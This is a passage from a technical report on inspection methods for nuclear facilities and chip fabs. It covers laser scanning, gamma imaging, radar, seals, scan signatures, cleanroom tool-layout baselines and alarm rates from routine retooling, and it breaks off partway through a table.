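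Neither site changed as much as "constant alteration" might suggest. Excavation mostly adds new tunnels and leaves the old walls in place, which provides plenty of unchanged rock for registration. The JRC's paper calls the Pierrelatte stores "fairly static". A room where workers had rearranged most of the equipment between visits would be a much harder test, and there seems to be no public account of such a test in nuclear safeguards.

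Inspectors also have to be careful about when they update the reference model, because an undeclared alteration can become part of it during an update, just as it can during the first scan. The safe order is to compare the scans, visit the marked places, check the explanation against the operator's current declaration, and only then update the reference model.

Frequent updates could also hide gradual changes. Suppose the threshold is 10 mm and an operator moves a partition by 8 mm between visits. Comparing each scan with the latest model would not reveal the moves, but after five of them the partition would be 40 mm from its original position. Inspectors can prevent this by keeping every old version of the model and occasionally comparing a new scan with the first one. They would also need the old versions if they later found a mistake in an update.

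A model built section by section can accumulate error. If inspectors register each new section only to the one before it, with an independent error of 3 mm each time, the typical error after 20 sections is 3 × √20, or about 13 mm. If all the errors were in the same direction, it would be 60 mm. Surveyors avoid this by fixing targets to the rock and measuring their positions independently, so that each new section is tied directly to the same coordinate system.

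## What can a laser scan not show?

Fixed targets can keep a reference model accurate for decades, but even a perfect model contains only the surfaces the laser hit on the day of the scan. It doesn't show the inside of a tank, the liquid in a pipe or the steel inside a wall. Inspectors need other instruments to check these, and seals and cameras to cover the months between scans.

### Inside tanks and pipes

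A scan gives a tank's outside dimensions, from which inspectors can estimate its capacity, but it does not show how thick the wall is, which also affects capacity. A tall cylinder 200 mm across on the outside holds about 29 per cent less with a 20 mm wall than with a 5 mm wall.

An ultrasonic gauge can measure the wall's thickness. The inspector presses a probe against the outside, and the gauge times a sound pulse that travels to the inner face and back. The IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011) gives a typical range of 1.2 to 200 mm for steel. The gauge measures only the outermost layer, so it would miss a second wall or a partition further in. At Rokkasho, inspectors checked the insides of vessels by eye, with cameras and sketch pads.

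Once a plant is running, inspectors also want to know what its equipment is doing. They can connect their own pressure sensors to a tank's measuring tubes and work out how much liquid it holds. Other sensors continuously record temperature, flow or vibration. These could reveal a change in operation that leaves every surface in place, such as gas taking a new route through existing valves. But a sensor covers only the pipe or tank it is attached to, so inspectors still need the scan to check that no other pipe bypasses it.

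### Joining gamma imaging to a laser scan

Uranium and plutonium emit gamma rays, some of which pass through steel that would stop a laser beam. A gamma imager detects which direction the rays came from. Two US national laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Lawrence Berkeley, combined a gamma imager with a 3DLR.

Their imager uses Compton scattering. A gamma ray hits one part of the detector, loses some energy, changes direction and stops in another part. If it deposits energy E₁ at the first point and E₂ at the second, both in thousands of electronvolts (keV), the angle θ through which it turned is given by

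cos θ = 1 − 511 × (1/E₂ − 1/(E₁ + E₂))

A 1,408 keV ray that loses half its energy at the first point has turned by about 50 degrees, so the source must lie somewhere on a cone at that angle to the line between the two points. The cones from many rays cross at the source.

The laser scan provides the distance to each object. If two objects 2 m and 4 m away produce the same count rate, the farther one is emitting four times as much. The scan also shows which pipe or tank lies in the direction of the radiation source.

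The researchers tested the combined instrument by hiding a 1 m long source of radioactive europium-152 to imitate an undeclared pipe carrying nuclear material. Durst and colleagues report that the instrument found the source, but the test was in an open laboratory, without the crowded pipework of a real process cell.

Each measurement also took 30 minutes to several hours, compared with three to five minutes for a laser scan. A room that needed six positions might take half an hour to scan with the laser and 12 hours to image at two hours per position. Durst and colleagues put the cost of the combined system at $500,000 and recommended spending another $500,000 on development and a realistic trial.

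Uranium is harder to detect through steel than europium. By standard absorption figures, about 45 per cent of europium's 1,408 keV gamma rays pass through 2 cm of steel without interacting, compared with about 8 per cent of uranium-235's main gamma rays, at 186 keV. Compton imaging also works best at high energies.

Oak Ridge National Laboratory used a different method, coded-aperture imaging. A mask with a pattern of holes casts a shadow on the detector, and the shadow's position gives the direction of the source. *A Mechanically-Cooled, Highly-Portable, HPGe-Based, Coded-Aperture Gamma-Ray Imager* (2010) describes a tripod-mounted version weighing about 25 kg, which replaced a prototype that weighed about 100 kg and needed fresh coolant every few days. Two ordinary cameras on the imager record the shapes in view so that software can match them to a separate laser scan.

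*Combining Measurements with Three-Dimensional Laser Scanning System and Coded Aperture Gamma-Ray Imaging* describes a survey of a working uranium facility, also carried out by Oak Ridge. Software merged the laser and gamma-ray results into a 3D model marked with the locations of the radioactive sources. The survey is better evidence than the europium test because the plant and the uranium were real. But the abstract gives no detection or false alarm rates and doesn't mention a blind test.

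The method has since improved, mainly at locating material. Ziock, Daughhetee and colleagues (2023), in *2023 Annual Report*, call gamma imaging mature for that purpose. Measuring the amount of material remains harder, because the software has to correct for distance and for whatever lies between the material and the detector.

Their project uses the H420, a commercial imager that the IAEA also has. Its Compton images have a resolution of about 20 degrees, or nearly 2 m at a distance of 5 m, so neighbouring pipes would blur together. When the team asked the IAEA what it needed, the IAEA said it wanted long measurements from fixed positions. Its first aim was to confirm that the imager assigned each radiation spectrum to the right object.

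Gamma imaging detects material, so it can't find an undeclared pipe that has never held any, but it might find residue in an emptied one. A laser scan could find either pipe if the pipe was in view and missing from the baseline, but could not show whether the pipe had ever carried uranium.

### Behind walls and under floors

Ground-penetrating radar can find an empty pipe in concrete. An antenna sends short radio pulses into the floor or wall, and a receiver picks up echoes from objects whose electrical properties differ from those of the concrete. As with the laser, the depth is half the travel time multiplied by the speed, but the speed depends on the material. Jung and colleagues used 0.12 m per nanosecond for a concrete beam, so an echo after 5 nanoseconds would come from a depth of 30 cm.

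Radar can reportedly reach 15 m in dry sand, granite or concrete, but sometimes reaches less than 1 m in wet ground or clay. Lower frequencies reach deeper but show less detail. At the wave speed in that beam, a 250 MHz wave is 48 cm long and a 1.5 GHz wave is 8 cm long. By a common rule of thumb, radar can separate two layers if they are at least a quarter of a wavelength apart, which is 12 cm at 250 MHz and 2 cm at 1.5 GHz.

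Jung and colleagues show radar images of the beam and of a metal box under a floor, next to drawings of what was there. An inspector looking for an undeclared pipe would have no such drawing, and the steel bars in reinforced concrete would also produce echoes. Durst and colleagues report that the IAEA's radar unit was heavy, needed a trained technician and produced images that were often hard to interpret. Better 3D imaging software worked well for finding buried drums and vessels at Hanford, a US nuclear site with desert soil. Durst and colleagues still wanted a trial on pipes in concrete and on equipment under 1 to 3 m of soil.

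A laser scan can sometimes suggest where to use the radar. The JRC developed a vehicle-mounted scanner for surveying whole sites, and Durst and colleagues say it can record dips in the ground above buried pipes.

Infrared cameras detect heat, so they can reveal a hot pipe behind a wall if it warms the surface in front of it. The IAEA's camera can distinguish temperatures 0.1°C apart at around 30°C. It could also show that a visible pipe is in use, which a laser scan can't do. Jung and colleagues illustrate the method with pipes in a heating and cooling room, and with the outside of a building at the end of a sunny afternoon, when slabs and walls had warmed differently. These examples show what the camera can pick up, but they don't test how often it finds something hidden. A well-insulated pipe, or one at room temperature, would probably not show up.

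### What equipment is made of

Two pipes of the same size look the same in a scan even if one is ordinary steel and the other is a special alloy. The difference can matter because some materials have both civil and weapons uses. An X-ray fluorescence instrument can identify the material by directing X-rays at its surface, which makes each element emit X-rays at characteristic energies. The IAEA's portable version weighs 1.4 kg, and such devices can identify most alloys in seconds.

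Jung and colleagues tested the method on a reference sample of known composition:

| Element | Declared | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Copper | 59.0% | 63.7% |
| Zinc | 40.0% | 37.5% |
| Nickel | 0.025% | 0.24% |
| Iron | 0.0004% | 0.26% |

This is accurate enough to identify the sample as brass, but the iron reading is about 650 times too high, so an inspector shouldn't rely on the method to measure trace elements. The method also measures only the surface, so the result for a painted pipe could be for the paint rather than the pipe.

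### Between two visits

Matching scans show only that a room looked the same on two dates. If an operator changed the pipework after the first scan and restored it before the second, the comparison would find no difference, however accurate the scanner was.

More visits would help, but only up to a point. Suppose an alteration lasts 30 days. One unannounced visit on a random day of the year has about an 8 per cent chance of falling within that period. The chance that at least one visit does so rises to 29 per cent with four such visits and 64 per cent with twelve. If the operator knows the dates in advance, the chance could be close to zero.

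Inspectors therefore rely on seals and cameras to cover the time between visits. In 2009, the IAEA had about 1,133 surveillance cameras in place. That year its staff removed and checked about 19,700 seals and checked about 8,500 more without removing them.

A seal can show that somebody opened a door, but not what they did inside. A new scan can then show whether any visible alteration remains. Seals are impractical on rooms that people use every day, which was part of the problem at Pierrelatte. A camera can record the work, but objects block its view just as they block a laser.

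Monitoring systems have to keep working when nobody is there. The IAEA gives its unattended systems backup power for short power cuts and tests them for at least 90 days before installation. In 2025, the IAEA reported approving a dual system of containment and surveillance at a dry storage facility in Brazil. A dual system has two independent measures, so that one failure doesn't leave a gap. The IAEA had also approved routine remote data transmission at reactors in the United Arab Emirates, which could let inspectors learn of a fault before their next visit.

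### Can inspectors trust the stored scan?

A scan that shows no change from the baseline means little if the baseline was wrong. Durst and colleagues stress that design verification depends on the quality of the information the operator supplies.

Somebody with access could also alter the file later. If they added a pipe to the stored model, software would find no difference when the same pipe appeared in the plant. According to the IAEA's equipment handbook, data from unattended instruments must come from the intended source, be unchanged and belong to a known time. A straightforward inference is that the same rules should apply to scan files.

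A digital signature can provide most of this:

1. The scanner calculates a short digest, a string of characters that depends on every part of the file.
2. It signs the digest with a secret key.
3. At the next visit, the inspector's software recalculates the digest and uses a matching public key to check the signature.

The digital signature check fails if anyone has moved a single point in the point cloud. But an old scan keeps its valid signature, so somebody could present last year's file as this year's. The signed data therefore need to include a reliable time stamp or a counter. The scanner should also sign the file before it reaches any computer that the operator can use.

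Inspectors can use a digital signature to detect tampering with a scan, but not to restore the original. For that they need a protected copy, which is hard to arrange where scans have to stay at the plant. They could still take the scan's cryptographic digest back to Vienna, because it is typically only 32 bytes long and nobody could reconstruct a room from it. This would fit the rules at Rokkasho, but it is a suggestion, not a documented practice there.

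The protection also has to last as long as the baseline is in use, which may be 40 years. The handbook notes that the right length for a cryptographic key depends mainly on how long the data need protecting. Inspectors would probably have to sign the baseline again as older methods became weaker.

The joint seal on the computer or cabinet shows whether anyone has opened it. Inspectors also need to protect the comparison software and its settings, because a higher detection threshold could hide a change even if both scans were genuine.

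### Without nuclear material

Of the instruments described here, only gamma imaging and the radiation sensors used in unattended monitoring depend on radioactivity. Radar, infrared cameras, ultrasonic gauges and X-ray fluorescence work on ordinary materials, and X-ray fluorescence uses an X-ray tube instead of a radioactive source. Seals, cameras and digital signatures would work in any building.

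Inspectors would still lose a lot without gamma imaging. Radiation from an undeclared pipe in a nuclear plant is strong evidence by itself, because it shows that the pipe holds, or once held, radioactive material. Heat from an unfamiliar pipe in an ordinary factory could have many innocent causes. Inspectors there would need a declaration of what each machine should be doing, and sensors or production records to check it. This would matter in a chip factory, where an operator may be able to change what the factory produces without moving any tools.

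## Could laser scans record the tool layout of a chip factory's cleanroom?

Laser scans could probably record at least the positions and outlines of the larger tools. Chipmakers already use laser scanners to plan where new equipment will fit. But nobody appears to have published a trial of scanning a working cleanroom for an inspection, so this answer is based on construction projects, results from other kinds of factory, and a good deal of inference.

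### The layout of a fab

Ghosh (2015), in *Analyzing the Impact of Building Information Modeling (BIM) on Labor Productivity*, describes how fabs are laid out. In the cleanroom, air flows down from filters in the ceiling and out through a raised floor of perforated aluminium tiles, each about 60 cm square. Pipes, cables and drains run under the tiles, above a concrete slab with openings for pipes. Below the slab is the sub-fab, which houses vacuum pumps, heat exchangers, gas cabinets and electrical equipment. A scan of the cleanroom alone would therefore miss much of what each tool depends on.

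Some cleanrooms are a single open hall, called a ballroom. Others alternate clean bays, which contain the fronts of the tools, with less clean service corridors called chases. In most large modern fabs, vehicles hanging from ceiling rails carry wafers between tools in closed boxes.

The floor can be very crowded. Ghosh reports that a typical cleanroom of 100,000 square feet (about 9,300 square metres) can hold up to 1,000 tools of 300 to 500 types. At the fab Ghosh studied, each tool took up 5 to 37 square metres. A scan should easily show a tool of that size, but the steel tubes that carry special gases are 6 to 10 mm across. That is no more than the 3DLR's threshold of about a centimetre, so a scan that recorded every tool could still miss a new gas line.

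Lithography machines are the largest tools. Chipmakers also call them scanners, but they are unrelated to laser scanners. One current model is ASML's EXE:5200B, an EUV machine with "high-NA" optics, which collect light over a wider angle to print finer patterns. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* cites Intel as saying that it weighs 150,000 kg, arrives in 250 crates and takes 250 engineers six months to assemble. According to Converge Digest, its predecessor, the EXE:5000, filled 43 freight containers on its way to Intel in Oregon and needed 20 trucks for the last part of the trip. AnandTech's *ASML's First High-NA EUV Litho Scanner Arrives At Intel* says high-NA machines are significantly bigger than earlier EUV machines and need new fab structures.

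ASML doesn't appear to publish the machine's outer dimensions or a list of its service connections. Inspectors would need both for a baseline and would have to get them from the chipmaker's installation documents or from ASML.

### How chipmakers use scanning now

The best-documented case is the fab that Ghosh studied. In January 2013 its owner began a project to install about 790 new tools and convert about 300 existing ones while chip production continued. The owner wrote a laser-scanning specification that covered tolerances, quality control and data storage. Contractors then used a 3D model based on the scans to design pipes and cable routes.

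The contractors didn't trust the model, so they checked it by walking through the site before they started designing. Preparing the drawings for a tool typically took 33 days, and about 60 per cent of the effort went into verifying information. Ghosh found that contractors struggled to know the building's exact state, because conditions kept changing and not everyone heard about each change. The scans may well have been accurate when they were made, but they soon went out of date.

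Cribbs (2016), in *Workflow Management Using Building Information Modeling (BIM) for Prefabrication*, returned to the same fab, where workers could install up to 300 tools at once. Contractors used scans to record conditions before design, re-check them as work went on, and check the accuracy of the building's 3D model. Of the 16 staff who answered a survey, 10 agreed that scans of the whole facility could replace that model, but 12 said someone still needed to walk the site. This suggests that people who use fab scans every day value them but wouldn't rely on them alone.

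Scanning also seems common elsewhere in the industry. A webinar page from SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, credits the surveying company ZELUS with over 80 million square feet (about 7.4 million square metres) of semiconductor buildings. The contractor AM has described plans to scan a customer's sub-fab continuously during construction. Woolpert's *From Point Clouds to Schedule Confidence* promotes repeated scans for checking that equipment is in the right place. GPRS's *Maintaining a Pristine Cleanroom Environment* offers cleanroom scans with an accuracy of 2 to 4 mm.

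These companies all sell scanning services, so their pages are better evidence that fab owners buy scans than that the scans are accurate. No public account seems to give the area covered, time taken and measured accuracy for a scan of a working cleanroom.

### Shiny surfaces and narrow aisles

A car factory provides some of the missing measurements. Petschnigg, Spitzner and colleagues (2021), in *From a Point Cloud to a Simulation Model*, scanned 13 stations on an assembly line while production was stopped. They compared several ways of recording a station, scoring completeness by the share of points within 10 mm of a reference model:

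| Method | Accuracy (standard deviation) | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Four laser scans | 5.3 mm | 41% |
| Six laser scans | 4.8 mm | 51% |
| Six laser scans plus photographs | 6.2 mm | 64% |

An accuracy of 5 mm is more than enough to show that a tool has been moved by half a metre. Completeness is the bigger problem, since even the best method scored well below 100 per cent. The team also had to delete about 40 per cent of the points, mostly because of motion blur and reflections from shiny paint.

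A cleanroom full of polished steel and glass could be harder to scan. If the beam hits a mirror-like panel at an angle, it may bounce away without returning, which leaves a hole in the point cloud. It may also bounce onto another object and come back the same way. The scanner calculates positions as if light had travelled in a straight line, so if the panel is 3 m away and the reflected object is 4 m from the panel, it records a false point 7 m away, apparently inside or behind the tool. When somebody later moves the reflected object, the false point moves too, and the software reports a change in the tool even though the tool hasn't changed.

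Surveyors often coat shiny objects with a matt powder, but no fab would allow that in a cleanroom. Inspectors could instead scan each panel from several angles and keep only the surfaces that appear in the same place each time. They could also delete any points behind a panel they know to be solid.

Narrow aisles make the sides of tools harder to scan. If the scanner stands 0.6 m from a row of cabinets, a spot 6 m along the row is about ten times as far away as the nearest spot, and the beam hits it at a very shallow angle. At the scanner's popular industrial setting of 10,000 points per turn, scan points there would be about 38 mm apart along the cabinet, compared with 4 mm on a surface facing the scanner at the same distance. Inspectors would therefore need to scan from closely spaced positions. In a bay-and-chase layout, they would also have to enter the chases to record the backs of the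 tools.

Vibration could also cause errors. Ghosh notes that critical tools are about 100 times more sensitive to vibration than people are, so designers make the main floor very stiff. That should help a laser scanner too, but a tripod on the raised floor stands on removable tiles, which might shift slightly when someone walks past. FMJ's *Keeping Pace*, an article by the head of ZELUS, advises surveyors to inspect each scan by hand for breaks caused by vibration. Fixed targets on the building's columns would show whether the scanner had tilted.

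### Moving vehicles, dust and light

Petschnigg and colleagues were able to scan while the assembly line stood still, but a fab normally runs day and night. The operator might be able to keep vehicles out of one bay for a few minutes at a time. Otherwise, inspectors could scan from each position twice and keep only the points that appeared in both scans. This would remove most passing vehicles and people but double the scanning time.

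Petschnigg and colleagues also considered putting scanners on vehicles that already move around a factory. In a fab, an overhead vehicle could carry a scanner, which would capture the tops of the tools and might allow daily scans. But they warn that combining thousands of scans from moving vehicles would be difficult, and that many of the changes detected would be irrelevant, such as a forklift parked in a different place.

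Inspectors would also have to avoid contaminating the room. Ghosh gives the limit for a very clean room, class ISO 3, as 1,000 particles of 0.1 micrometres or larger per cubic metre of air. Suppose completely clean air flows down past the scanner at 0.4 m per second over an area of one square metre. That is 24 cubic metres a minute, so the scanner could release up to 24,000 such particles a minute without the air exceeding the limit. Nobody appears to have published how many particles a surveying scanner's motor, bearings and fan release, but technicians could measure this with a particle counter in a test chamber.

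Contractors already bring equipment into cleanrooms, and workers there wear protective suits, so a scanner would not be an entirely new kind of risk. Many tools in ballroom fabs also have their own enclosures with cleaner air inside. The scanner could stay in the cleanroom permanently, in a cabinet sealed by both the inspectors and the operator, so that it would not need cleaning before every visit.

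The laser is less of a concern, although it must not expose the light-sensitive coating on the wafers, which is called photoresist. Autocar Professional's *Bosch building one of world’s most modern chip factories* (2021) explains that the cleanroom at Bosch's plant in Dresden has yellow light without any ultraviolet, so that the lighting doesn't accidentally expose coated wafers. Whether light can expose the coating depends largely on the energy of each photon, which in electronvolts is

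E = 1,240 / λ

where λ is the wavelength in nanometres. Many surveying scanners use infrared light at about 1,550 nm, which gives 0.8 electronvolts per photon. Yellow light at 580 nm gives 2.1, and the ultraviolet light in a common type of lithography machine, at 193 nm, gives 6.4. The scanner's photons therefore carry less than half the energy of the room lighting that fabs already consider safe. The wafers also spend nearly all their time inside tools or closed boxes.

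Some older scanners use green lasers, at about 2.3 electronvolts, which is closer to the range that fabs filter out. Inspectors should avoid those and switch off any white lamp or camera flash. They would also need to check that the beam didn't interfere with the optical sensors on the transport vehicles, because even an infrared laser that is harmless to wafers could stop production if a sensor registered it as an obstacle.

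### How long would a baseline take?

Bosch's Dresden cleanroom, which Autocar Professional lists at 10,000 square metres, is a useful example for an estimate. The number of scanner positions depends on how crowded the room is. The closest published comparison for a fairly open layout is a brick factory. GPRS's *Brick Manufacturer Uses 3D Laser Scanning for Facility Upgrades* reports 279 scans of 150,000 square feet in two days, or one position for every 50 square metres. A crowded fab would need more positions, and one per 20 square metres seems a reasonable guess.

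The brick factory job used two models of scanner. If both worked for two full eight-hour days, each position took about seven minutes, including moving the tripod. The estimate below allows eight minutes per position for people in cleanroom suits, and six hours of scanning a day:

| | Open layout | Crowded layout |
|---|---|---|
| Floor area per position | 50 m² | 20 m² |
| Positions | 200 | 500 |
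| Scanning time | 27 hours | 67 hours |
| Working days with one scanner | 5 | 11 |

Scanning a sub-fab of the same size as well would roughly double these figures. The figures don't include merging the scans, which took much longer than inspectors expected at Rokkasho, or lifting floor tiles to record the pipes underneath. Scanning every position twice, so that vehicles can be removed from the scans, would add about three minutes per position. A cleanroom ten times larger would take ten times as long.

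A full baseline would therefore take weeks, but inspectors wouldn't have to repeat all of it. On a later visit, they could scan a 1,000 square metre lithography area from about 50 positions in seven hours.

Cost shouldn't be a serious obstacle. Petschnigg and colleagues received quotes of €1 to €4 per square metre for laser scanning in car plants, or €10,000 to €40,000 for 10,000 square metres. Scanning a cleanroom would probably cost several times more, but Cribbs reports that a single tool can cost over $5 million.

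### What should the baseline contain?

A point cloud is hard to use by itself, because nothing in it identifies a particular shape as an etcher. The baseline should therefore link the scan to an equipment list, with an entry for each tool that contains:

- its type, maker and serial number;
- its position and orientation, measured from fixed targets on the building;
- its outline, including height;
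- its connections to power, exhaust, gases, liquids and drains, and the pumps that serve it in the sub-fab;
- any parts of it that the scanner couldn't see.

Fab owners already have much of this information. Ghosh describes a "utility matrix", a database of the services the fab's equipment needs, and says that tool makers supply 3D models, where available, with the exact coordinates of each connection point. SEMI publishes standard guides to installation documents and service connections, which inspectors could use as the basis for a common declaration form. Bosch has a 3D model of its Dresden plant that contains about half a million objects, including machinery, and each new machine comes with its own data model.

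With models like these, software could compare a scan directly with the declared layout without having to recognise every valve, a task Yin and colleagues found difficult in water-treatment plants. They also report that one method trained with labels on just 0.1 per cent of the points matched or beat a similar method trained with labels on all of them. If inspectors wanted to train software to recognise fab tools, a method like this would reduce the labelling needed inside a fab.

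Inspectors shouldn't assume that the owner's records are correct. Baścik and Warchoł say in *Updating hierarchical 3D models for P&ID purposes using LiDAR point clouds* that industrial plants rarely keep their piping diagrams up to date, partly because nobody has the time. An error in a fab's records could therefore be unintentional.

Baścik and Warchoł also suggest a practical way to sort differences between a scan and a model. They accepted anything within 30 mm, asked an operator to check differences of 30 to 100 mm, and treated larger ones as objects missing from the model. In one view, about 2 million of the 6.25 million points fell into this last group, most of them from a temporary partition. Inspectors would need a similar category for ladders, crates and partitions. Otherwise, they could easily miss the few differences that mattered.

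A scan can't confirm a machine's identity. Two generations of a tool may have the same cabinet, and an engineer can replace the parts inside without changing the outside. The project that Ghosh studied included about 300 tools that contractors converted in place, and some of those conversions may have left the outside almost unchanged. Inspectors would have to read the serial number on each tool. Because somebody could swap the plate, they would also have to compare that number with the one in the tool's software and with the maker's shipping and service records.

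### Would it be simpler to tag and count the tools?

Tagging would probably work for lithography machines, because there are relatively few of them. Van Gerven (2025), in *ASML ships first high-NA EUV production scanner*, reported in July 2025 that the EXE:5200B that had just shipped was only the sixth high-NA machine ASML had completed. As the only supplier, ASML would know where it had sent each one. If a fab had 30 lithography machines and an inspector spent ten minutes on each, attaching a tamper-evident tag and reading the serial number, the job would take five hours. The operator would have less reason to object than to a laser scan, because tagging would produce no detailed record of the room.

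Hiding an extra machine would also be difficult. An inspector walking through the cleanroom would see a 150-tonne machine even without a laser scanner, and the operator would have to conceal months of assembly work.

However, tags only show that the tagged machines are still there. Inspectors would have to search the room for untagged ones, which is harder when there are hundreds of smaller tools that look much alike. Tagging 1,000 tools at five minutes each would take 83 hours, longer than the estimate for scanning the same room. A scan would also record new pipe connections in an empty space, which might show that the operator was preparing to install something.

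It seems most sensible to tag and count the lithography machines first, and to scan only if inspectors also need to know about the other tools or their connections. Which tools matter would depend on the agreement. If lithography capacity limits the number of chips a fab can make, an accurate count of the lithography machines may be enough.

### What would a layout give away?

Anyone who could count the lithography machines could estimate how much the fab produces. For example, ten EXE:5200Bs, each running 80 per cent of the time at the 175 wafers an hour that van Gerven reports, could expose about a million wafer layers a month. If each wafer needed 20 layers on these machines, the fab could process about 51,000 wafers a month. The numbers of etchers and deposition tools would give clues about the manufacturing steps, and the gas connections could suggest which chemicals the fab uses.

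But inspectors would need to do the same calculation to check a declared number of chips. An agreement could keep the count from competitors, but there would be little point in inspecting if inspectors couldn't know it either. Details of the process are easier to protect, because inspectors may not need them.

There is little direct evidence of how chipmakers treat this information. Ghosh had limited access to performance data because the project was sensitive and companies wanted to protect their competitive advantage, and the thesis disguises the contractors' names. But the owner had hired 17 trade contractors, who shared 3D models on a common computer platform. Some outsiders could evidently see the layout, although the owner chose them and presumably had contracts with them. A chipmaker might be much less willing to show it to inspectors sent by a rival government.

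Inspectors could leave the scans at the fab under joint seal, as they did at Rokkasho. The scans would fit on a single drive. At 50 million points per scan and 16 bytes per point, 500 scans would take up about 400 gigabytes.

They could also store less detail. Software could crop the scan to agreed areas, or divide the room into 10 cm cubes and record only whether each cube contained a surface. This would still show the outline of a cabinet, but not the size or shape of a 6 mm gas tube, so inspectors couldn't check small connections this way. Physical covers have a similar drawback, as they do in enrichment plants.

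A sealed computer that releases only a list of changes, as suggested for enrichment plants, could work here too. An entry might read "new object, 2 by 3 m, in bay 14". But the list could become sensitive, because a year of entries might show that the fab was expanding or introducing a new process.

### Why not compare hashes?

Inspectors might be able to keep only a cryptographic hash of the scan instead of the scan itself. If the hashes of two scans matched, inspectors would know that the room was unchanged without seeing either scan.

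But two laser scans never match exactly, even when nothing in the room has moved, and changing one digit in a file completely changes its digest. The digests would therefore differ every time, and comparing them wouldn't show whether somebody had moved a tool or the scanner had measured a wall 0.1 mm further away.

Rounding the measurements doesn't solve this. Suppose software reduces each scan to 1,000 coordinates for the corners of the tools, each with an independent error of 2 mm, and rounds them to the nearest 10 cm. A coordinate near a rounding boundary can round either way. On average, about 23 of the 1,000 would round differently in the second scan, and the chance that all of them matched would be about one in eight billion. Even rounding to the nearest metre would produce a match only about one time in ten, and it would hide most small moves.

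Software compares scans by measuring the distances between their points, so it needs the coordinates themselves. Some cryptographic methods let two parties compute a result together without showing each other their data. They would be very slow for billions of points, but might be practical for a list of 1,000 tool positions. Nobody appears to have tried these methods on a factory scan.

Hashes would work for the equipment list, because a serial number is either the same or different. The operator could add a long random number to each entry, so that nobody could guess its contents, and then give inspectors a digest of the result. On a visit, inspectors would choose 50 tools at random. The operator would reveal those 50 entries, and the inspectors would check them against the digests and then against the machines. The rest of the list would stay secret, and the operator couldn't rewrite an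 entry after learning which tools the inspectors had picked.

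## Would routine retooling cause too many alarms?

Routine retooling probably wouldn't cause too many alarms if the operator declared each tool job in advance and inspectors could match those declarations to the changes the scanner finds. Without good declarations, inspectors could face about 200 alarms in one visit, nearly all of them harmless. Nobody appears to have tested this in a working fab, so the alarm counts below are based on assumed inputs and are mainly useful for showing which inputs matter.

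### What can happen when inspectors compare two scans

There are four possible outcomes for any object in the room. In a fab, they might look like this:

- False alarm: the software reports that an etcher has moved, but the apparent shift comes from a reflection in its steel panel.
- Nuisance alarm: workers have replaced a pump, but the agreement doesn't restrict pumps.
- Relevant change found: the software marks a lithography tool that the operator never declared.
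- Relevant change missed: the undeclared tool stands where no scanner position had a view of it, or the software matches it to the wrong declaration.

Better scanning and registration reduce false alarms but not nuisance alarms, which are caused by real changes. A better scanner will usually detect more of those changes. To reduce nuisance alarms, inspectors have to know more about the operator's plans or agree to ignore some kinds of change.

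The agreement would have to define which changes are relevant. Installing a new lithography tool is an obvious candidate if the aim is to limit chip production. Removing a tool from a declared fab could matter just as much, because the tool could end up in a secret fab.

### How often do fabs change?

The clearest figures come from the fab that Ghosh studied, whose owner planned to install about 790 tools and convert about 300 more while production continued. Assuming the work took two years, inspectors visiting every three months would have found an average of about 136 new or converted tools per visit. This was a major project, so an ordinary year should bring fewer changes.

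New fabs change even faster. Hamling's *Tooling up the CHIPS Act*, an article for the consultancy Deloitte, mentions installing hundreds of tools while starting up a new fab. A baseline scan taken during installation would be out of date within days. Inspectors would do better to scan each bay once its tools are in place.

Owners also rebuild established fabs. In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chairman C.C. Wei said the company was converting tools at its Tainan site from its 5-nanometre process to its newer 3-nanometre one. TSMC also plans to wind down two old fabs and use the space to support its most advanced chips. A converted tool may stay in place, but clearing out a cleanroom would make the room's baseline useless. Wei's prepared remarks don't give the number of tools involved.

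US government documents also treat retooling as ordinary work. The *Final Programmatic Environmental Assessment* (2024) from the CHIPS Program Office, which subsidises American chip factories, covers three kinds of project at existing fabs: adding cleanroom space, modernising to increase production, and modernising to make new products. SIA, the US chip industry's trade association, mentions one such project at a BAE Systems fab in New Hampshire, where about $35 million in federal money will help replace ageing tools (SIA, 2024).

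A yearly tool replacement rate for an ordinary fab is hard to find, so this estimate assumes a cleanroom with 1,000 tools that each stay for ten years. Workers would remove 100 tools a year and install 100 others, so an inspector who came once a year would find about 200 changes.

Figures for the daily movement of carts, panels and transport vehicles are also hard to find, but the numbers could easily be larger. Suppose the room contains 300 carts, ladders, crates and other movable objects, and all of them have moved by the next scan. Each would appear twice on the displacement map, at its old position and its new one, for a total of 600 changes, three times as many as the tools.

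Scanning each position twice would remove most moving vehicles but not parked carts, which would appear in both scans. The simplest solution is for the operator to clear the aisles before inspectors arrive. Any carts left behind would cause nuisance alarms, but an inspector could probably dismiss most of them at a glance.

### Why the software has to group points into objects

A point-by-point comparison would flag too many unchanged points to be useful as a list of alarms. By chance, about 5 per cent of unchanged points exceed the 95 per cent threshold in Lague and colleagues' formula. For two cleanroom scans with a combined 100 million points, 50 million in each, the software would flag about 5 million points even if nothing had moved.

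Most of these flagged points would be scattered around the room, whereas a new cabinet would produce thousands of flagged points side by side. The software can therefore group neighbouring flagged points into objects and discard the isolated ones. If the errors were independent, the probability that 20 particular neighbours would all exceed the threshold by chance would be 0.05²⁰, or about one in 10²⁶.

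The errors are not independent, however. A registration error shifts a whole wall at once, and a mirror-like panel can produce a convincing copy of an object on the other side of the aisle. Grouping removes random noise but not errors shaped like objects.

The 95 per cent threshold is also too loose for objects. Suppose the room contains 5,000 of them, counting pumps, cabinets and large pipes as well as tools. If each has a 5 per cent error rate, an average of 250 unchanged objects would cause false alarms on every visit. At a 99.99 per cent threshold, the average falls to 0.5.

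The stricter test raises the multiplier in the formula from 1.96 to 3.89, so a threshold of 7 mm becomes about 14 mm. This makes no practical difference to finding a tool two metres wide, but it would matter to an inspector looking for new gas tubes.

### A worked example

Suppose 200 changes have been made since the last visit. One is relevant and undeclared, and the other 199 are harmless. The software has a 90 per cent chance of finding the relevant change. Assume it also finds every harmless one, the worst case for the inspectors' workload, and raises no false alarms. Matching the changes against the operator's declared work then clears 95 per cent of the harmless ones.

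Harmless alarms left = 199 × 0.05 = 9.95

Relevant alarms expected = 1 × 0.9 = 0.9

Share of alarms that matter = 0.9 / (0.9 + 9.95) = 0.083

The inspectors would have about 11 alarms to resolve, and roughly 1 in 12 would matter. The following table changes one input at a time:

| Input changed | Harmless alarms left | Alarms that matter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1 in 12 |
| Detection rises to 99% | 10 | 1 in 11 |
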